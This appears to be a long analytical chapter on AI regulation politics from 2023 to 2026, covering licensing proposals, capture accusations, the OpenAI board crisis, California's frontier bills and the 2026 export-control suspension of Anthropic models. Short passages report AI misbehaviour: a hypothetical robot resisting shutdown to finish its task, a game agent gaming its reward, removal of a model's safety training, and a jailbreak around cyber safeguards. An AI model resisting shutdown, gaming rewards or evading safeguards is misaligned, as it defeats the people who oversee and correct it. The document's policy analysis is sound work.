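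Six days later Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI systems far beyond human ability. They thought the world would probably need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority could inspect AI systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could adopt some of its rules voluntarily before countries made them law. The three also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, similar to what Amodei would propose in 2026.

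The proposed authority would be stronger than the IAEA, on which it was modeled. The IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons and reports violations to the UN Security Council, but it cannot close a reactor. Its inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are rare and detectable. For AI, OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which might reveal a huge training run but not what the finished model could do.

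The fourth appeal came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In a single sentence, it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. No leader of Meta signed. The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

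| Appeal | What would trigger control | Who would decide | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if they refused | Stop training for at least six months |
| Altman's testimony | Dangerous abilities, or computing power as a substitute | A US agency, with independent auditors | Refuse or revoke a licence |
| OpenAI's international authority | Capability or computing power above a threshold | An international body | Inspect, audit, test and restrict deployment |
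| Extinction statement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Congress created none of these bodies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials information about the largest models but no power to refuse a release.

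### Andreessen's bootleggers

AIwire (2023) reported that some experts applauded Altman's licensing idea while others disdained it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the fullest attack three weeks after Altman's testimony, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He used the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to explain the demand for regulation. His Baptists sincerely believed that AI could destroy humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking reform of 2010, after which the largest American banks grew larger.

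Andreessen accepted that attacking motives was not enough, so he also attacked the argument. He called the fear that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", because AI was mathematics and code and would not come alive any more than a toaster would. He complained that believers offered no testable hypothesis. He also wrote that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that their movement had become a cult. He thought the greatest danger was that China would win the AI race. He wanted companies to build as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, and thought existing criminal law covered nearly every misuse.

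The usual argument for the risk does not require a machine to be alive, so Andreessen's point about toasters doesn't answer it. Russell had explained the argument with a robot that someone orders to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it has no feelings about them. In 2023 it was uncertain whether real systems would behave like this. Andreessen's demand for a test was fair, but Altman had proposed tests three weeks earlier.

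Andreessen also applied the theory loosely. Bootleggers profit from the law itself, because Sunday closing removes their competitors. A researcher with a grant to study AI risk profits from public concern, and may keep the grant whether or not any law passes. If payment alone makes testimony suspect, then so is Andreessen's. TIME reported that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs made the same objection in notes on Andreessen's essay. He also noticed that Andreessen promised children an AI tutor of infinite compassion and later described AI as mere code that wanted nothing.

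Bruce Yandle, who devised the theory, was more cautious when he applied it to Altman in Reason. He thought Altman's moral appeal might be altruistic and added, "who can know?" In July Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", but his firm would not tell Fortune (2023) which companies he meant.

Altman's exemptions weaken the complaint about start-ups, since most would never train a model large enough to need a licence. They do not help an open-source developer whose model reaches the frontier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy. Revoking the licence would not remove those copies, so an agency would have a strong reason never to grant one.

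### Ng and LeCun on open models

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team and had taught Altman at Stanford, made this his main objection. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He told Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute that if such campaigns succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe.

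Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a big-company conspiracy. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that governments needed to start discussing superintelligence early. Hinton's reply is stronger because he gave up a position at a company that would supposedly benefit from his warning. But it shows only that one prominent Baptist was sincere, which is consistent with the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory.

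LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest. It had released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, and a licence requirement for powerful open models would have burdened it more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which kept their models closed. But the argument about concentrated power does not depend on Meta's interest. Open models let outside researchers examine AI without a company's permission, and they give customers an alternative if a supplier raises its prices.

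Open release also lets users remove a model's safety training. In October 2023 researchers reported that they had done this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. They did not show that the altered model could help anyone cause a catastrophe, so their result is a much stronger argument for testing open models for dangerous abilities before release than for a general ban. Supporters of licensing and defenders of open models could have agreed on such tests, but they would still have had to decide who could act on a bad result.

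### Bender and Gebru on present harms

Andreessen extended the word "doomer" to people who worried about hate speech and misinformation, as Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. Some of those people were among the doomers' sharpest critics. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the pause letter cited in its first footnote. They objected to the letter within days, together with Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major.

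Researchers whose work was cited in the letter calling for an AI pause agreed with some of its recommendations, including labels for synthetic media, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations by directing attention to imagined digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributed the harm to what people and companies were already doing with automated systems. It asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploited workers.

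A year later, Emily Bender (2024) developed the argument in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, where she wrote that doomers and boosters were "locked in their own conversation with each other". She said both groups described AI as enormously powerful and talked about the technology rather than the people who built it, sold it or were harmed by it. She listed harms that this conversation left out, such as the unpaid use of artists' work, low pay for workers who clean up a system's output, and biased decisions by algorithms. Her argument resembles Vinsel's about criti-hype, but she adds that the shared story distracts policymakers.

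People who signed the extinction statement answered that societies could deal with both kinds of harm. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the statement's press release. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested one part of the disagreement. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which they still ranked as more pressing. This is good evidence against the claim that the warnings distract the public, but we can infer little from it about legislators, who have limited time for hearings, or about foundations deciding which research to fund.

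Bender also wrote about a report commissioned by the US government, which suggested strict limits on models that used slightly more computing power than the best existing ones. She noted that "the bar is conveniently just beyond what's already been built". OpenAI's proposals had the same feature. In the essay on superintelligence, its leaders wrote that current systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that projects below a significant threshold should escape "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

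### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which would regulate products that OpenAI already sold. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of Time published documents showing that the company had lobbied to soften the act. One early proposal would have classed general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" and imposed strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued in a paper sent to officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not high risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

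The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not put general-purpose systems in that category and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties. In May, while touring Europe to promote global AI rules, Altman had said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

The two positions are consistent, since a company can believe that GPT-3 deserves light rules and that a much more powerful system deserves a licence. The record is still awkward because the European rules would have affected income OpenAI already had, while the licensing agency existed only in testimony. But OpenAI led the industry in 2023 and would probably have been the first company to need a licence, so its proposal carried a potential cost too.

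The lobbying therefore doesn't show that Altman's warnings were insincere. Other companies also sought weaker rules. Later in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation of the most general models after lobbying by smaller European companies, including Mistral, a French developer of open models. The record does show that lawmakers should give little weight to a company's support for regulation until there is a specific bill, such as the one introduced in California the next year.

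### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI had told the Senate that its unusual structure made it safer. A non-profit board controlled the profit-making company, and its duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity. On paper, few technology companies have had such an independent board. Investors could not vote directors out, and the company warned them to think of their money as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The board could dismiss the chief executive and decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence would stop covering new technology.

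On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

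On Monday Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part. Employees stood to lose money, because a collapse would have ended a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, and nobody had told them what he had done wrong. Late on Tuesday the company announced his return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

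Commentators quickly explained the dismissal as an attack by doomers. The Economist described a split between "doomers", who wanted to slow AI down, and "boomers", who wanted to speed it up. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much work on AI risk. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

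Later evidence does not fit this explanation well. Emmett Shear, whom the board named interim chief executive, said it had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm hired by the company concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, but people who had opposed Altman gave similar accounts. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had compiled a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

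Safety did matter indirectly. Toner also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and a board cannot supervise a risk if it cannot trust the person reporting on it. A nuclear power company or an airline would have reason to dismiss a chief executive for giving its board inaccurate safety information, whatever the directors thought about extinction.

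The episode is a discouraging test of company boards. The directors used the formal power that earlier AI ethics boards had lacked, but the dismissal failed because the employees and the computing power could go to Microsoft, where the board's duty to humanity would not apply. The directors made their position worse by refusing to explain themselves. Axon's ethics board had no formal power, but it had got further by publishing its reasons. Even a well-argued dismissal might have failed, though, because Microsoft's offer would still have stood. A licensing agency would not have had this weakness, because its rules would have applied to Microsoft too.

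### California's frontier model bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training and to be able to shut the model down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would also have legally protected employees who reported dangers, and later versions added annual outside audits.

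Under the bill, developers would not need a licence. They would assess their own models and certify to the state that they had followed the law, and the attorney general could sue developers that broke it. Wiener amended the bill considerably as it moved through the legislature, mostly in August.

| | Earlier versions | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| State body | A Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, funded by fees | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency |
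| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations or performing similarly | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million |
| Duty of the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or under an imminent threat |

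The division would have received companies' certifications and issued guidance. The board that replaced it would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, as well as experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The governor would have appointed five members and the legislature four. From 2027 the board would have approved changes to the computing threshold and rules for auditors, but only a court could have blocked a release.

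The threshold was again just above existing models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Anyone who altered another company's model would become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million on the changes.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. In July, Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the new division and the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted many of the changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, although he was not certain.

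Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, along with Ng, LeCun and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Ng thought the law should regulate applications instead of the technology, because a developer cannot foresee every use. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Wiener had responded to this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and by adding the $10 million rule. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over foreseeable changes to its model. Some investors told founders that they could go to prison, but the perjury clause had covered only deliberate lies to the state and was removed before the final vote.

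OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate national security risks. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a real law was proposed. It is reasonable to prefer federal law, since fifty sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, but Congress had no comparable bill near passage, so the practical alternative was no law. Fortune (2025) described Altman's May 2025 testimony to the Senate as "worlds away" from his earlier request for a licensing agency.

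These positions are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the capture theory, in which big AI companies want regulation to keep out rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed a bill that covered only very expensive models. A defender of the theory could say that they were waiting for a federal law they could shape. Anthropic fits the theory slightly better because it supported the bill after influencing it, but the changes it asked for weakened the bill for everyone, including its smaller competitors.

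Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not a company used it in a high-risk setting. He said he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

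His point about size had some merit. Two weeks earlier OpenAI had released o1, a model that improved its answers by computing for longer after a user asked a question. A limit on training does not measure that computing. The board could have adjusted the computing threshold, but the $100 million floor was in the statute, so cheaper models would have stayed outside the law however capable they became. Fredrickson had feared the same difficulty from a federal law on gene splicing.

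The argument was weaker as a reason to reject the whole bill. If small models are also dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover more models, and most of the bill's opponents had complained that it already covered too much. Newsom may also have had political reasons, since he wrote in his letter that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He appointed Li and two other academics to help design new safeguards. A year later he signed SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety plans but dropped the board and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

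## January 2025 to June 2026: the US government turns against "doomers", then blocks a release itself

Newsom's veto left the United States without a law on the most powerful AI models, and the next president, Donald Trump, did not want one. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, he cancelled the Biden order that had made developers report their largest training runs and share their safety tests. Over the next year his officials made the case against "doomers" federal policy. But in June 2026 his administration forced Anthropic's best models off the market and got OpenAI to limit a launch to customers the government had cleared.

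### Vance in Paris and the fight over state laws

Vance announced the new position at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States and Britain did not, according to the Associated Press (2025).

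Supporters took the speech as a defence of Thierer's permissionless innovation, and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it in those terms. Like Thierer, Vance allowed for exceptions. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". Deciding which concerns should count and who should judge them was the hard part, and the administration had no procedure for that when it needed one in 2026.

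Meanwhile, state legislatures were writing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Supporters argued that start-ups could not comply with fifty different sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, replied that Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange. Amodei also opposed the ban and asked for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

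Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to a defence bill that autumn and failed. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state law, so California's stayed in force. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discussed both the order and a split in the president's party between Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists. The split widened the following spring.

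### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong. He described them as predictions that one model would start improving itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said the leading models were instead clustering around similar scores.

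This was a better argument than most attacks on "doomers", because it concerned a prediction that evidence could contradict. But it applied only to the scenario in which one company gets far ahead of the others. Five competing models that can all break into a hospital's computers would be dangerous too, and close competition gives each developer a reason to hurry.

Two months later Sacks attacked Anthropic's motives in response to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. The essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), was based on a talk he had given in Berkeley. It compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark wrote, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature".

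He had some evidence for his fear. Anthropic's tests of its latest model had found more signs of "situational awareness", meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. AI tools were also beginning to write parts of the software for their successors. And training could produce goals that nobody intended. In 2016 he and Amodei had described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. It found a spot where it could drive in circles and hit the same targets again and again. The boat crashed into walls, caught fire and never finished the race.

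Clark's policy requests were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to unions, religious leaders and the wider public, and the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and badly behaved models. He didn't ask for a licence or a pause. But he predicted a crisis that would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan. The word "creature" also implied more than his evidence supported. Clark added in a note that his argument didn't depend on whether the systems were really self-aware, so he could have made it without the metaphor.

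Sacks responded on 14 October, writing that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Albergotti (2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*) read his core claim as being that talk of AI safety was merely a commercial tactic. Clark called the attack "perplexing", since the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

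Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He strongly agreed with Vance that the country should make the most of helpful applications such as medicine. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics", a line quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He defended Anthropic against the charge of regulatory capture mainly by pointing to the design of SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed and Newsom had signed on 29 September. The Decoder reported that no other major AI company had openly backed it.

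SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before releasing such a model, they must publish a report on what it is for and how people may use it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state doesn't approve the plan or the model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

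Amodei said the law applied only to companies above the revenue threshold. That was nearly right, but a smaller company that trained a huge model would still have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said he supported it partly because it separated large companies from small ones: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

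Sacks's claim about start-ups hardly applies to SB 53, because almost no start-up can afford a training run of that size. A company is also unlikely to keep its revenue below $500 million just to avoid publishing a safety plan, although thresholds can distort behaviour, as they did in France. Sacks's complaint about a "frenzy" was stronger, because state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and some would have burdened small firms. But most of the bills dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots for children and hiring software, so Anthropic seems unlikely to have been mainly responsible.

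Anthropic did have something to gain from SB 53. It already published a safety plan, so the law required little more of it and made less forthcoming competitors publish one too. This differs from the usual pattern of regulatory capture, because those competitors included Meta and Google, which are older and much bigger than Anthropic. Whether Anthropic's warnings also work as advertising is a separate question, which became a much bigger argument in the autumn of 2026.

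### Campaign money

Technology investors also organised to defeat politicians who wrote AI laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its main donors were Marc Andreessen's firm Andreessen Horowitz and, jointly, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI itself did not contribute. Meta put about $65 million into separate groups that focused on state elections.

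On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which finances super PACs that back candidates who support AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead the group. The gift was about a tenth of what Leading the Future and Meta had together committed.

The campaigners against regulation used "doomer" mainly in statements to reporters and other political insiders. Their advertisements to voters often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law similar to SB 53. One advertisement attacked him for having worked at the software company Palantir, because it worked for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, backed Leading the Future. The strategists evidently doubted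 that Democratic voters in Manhattan would turn against a candidate because he supported AI regulation.

The early results were mixed. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, an affiliate of Leading the Future spent heavily in support of two Democratic former members of Congress. Melissa Bean won in the eighth district, and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost to Donna Miller in the second. That month in North Carolina, a super PAC allied with Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam. Other well-funded groups, including cryptocurrency and pro-Israel donors, were active in several of the same contests, so nobody can say how many votes the AI money changed. The money may matter more as a threat, since legislators considering an AI bill know that sponsoring it could bring a million-dollar campaign against them.

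### The UN panel and Europe's delay

The administration opposed international committees as well as state laws. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel publishes an annual report summarising research on the risks and benefits of AI, but under its terms it may not recommend policies. Governments discuss what to do at a separate yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

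That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The panel controls nothing, so his objection makes sense only as a worry about what it might lead to. Governments created a scientific panel on climate change in 1988, for example, and its first report helped prepare the climate treaty they signed in 1992. The General Assembly approved the AI panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

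Meanwhile, the EU revised its AI Act before the largest part of it had begun to apply. The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, and requires the makers of these systems to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards telling companies how to comply were running late, and European industry had asked for a pause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

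The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. It also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

The revision took eight months, whereas Europe took decades to agree on looser rules for genetically modified crops. This is some evidence that legislators can correct early AI rules before they do much damage. The correction was still clumsy, because companies that had prepared on time spent money that slower competitors saved, and job applicants rejected by faulty software in 2026 have to wait longer for the law's protection. The delay also shows that legislators were wrong to set the original starting date without making it depend on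 finished standards.

### An order that "doomers wanted"

The US government's change of course began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of the programme, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

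Officials then drafted an executive order on AI and computer security. It would have set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government powerful new models up to 90 days before release. Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, had spoken to him since the previous evening. A source quoted in Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted".

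That description fit the order's supporters poorly. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures had asked for mandatory testing, a stronger measure. Most of the draft concerned the government's own computer security.

Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would harden into licensing, slow American companies and help China. Frazier and Rozenshtein took the drawbacks seriously. Six models had come out in one three-month period, so under a 90-day review all six could have been in testing at once. But they argued that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would rush out rules in response to the next serious cyber threat, which they thought would be worse.

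Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the review to 30 days, after some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and decides which ones count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and then choose with officials which "trusted partners" get the model before everyone else. Agencies had 60 days, until the beginning of August, to design the details, but the first crisis came ten days after the signing.

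### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its newest model with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking. A small group of customers had Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

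Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no quick way to tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
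| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for about 20 organisations that the government has approved; the Commerce Department lets roughly 100 companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was to ask the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had found a few minor, known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no safeguard could resist every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop every leading company from releasing new models.

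Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government did not publish the evidence outsiders needed to check that claim. The restrictions ended after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic may have fixed a real weakness, or both sides may have needed a way to end the dispute.

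Some observers suspected that the letter was revenge for an earlier dispute. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the letter. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote of the company's warnings about Mythos.

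The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that revenge was not the whole explanation. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House, yet officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 over similar security concerns. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never previously asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI still got gentler treatment, because it could plan a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

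### Old export law, new use

No law existed for stopping an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. These require a company to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department normally publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security, officials had used these letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

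The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

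Neither power clearly covered this case. Earlier proposals for AI controls had covered a model's weights, which a foreign government could copy and keep, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights. They only sent questions over the internet and got answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power. The letter also restricted every foreigner in the world under a rule about the spies of particular countries. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

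The procedure was as weak as the legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision or was required to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application. Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call", but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards.

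Kessler said the government made its own assessments of such risks and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for them. The Biden administration had founded the center as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's officials removed "safety" from its name in June 2025 and needed its testers in June 2026.

### Why companies wanted a fixed process

OpenAI called its limited launch voluntary. But it said that this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default" and that it was working with officials on a "repeatable process for future model releases", according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI sent the government names of customers, and the government responded. There were no published criteria, and customers whom officials turned down could not appeal.

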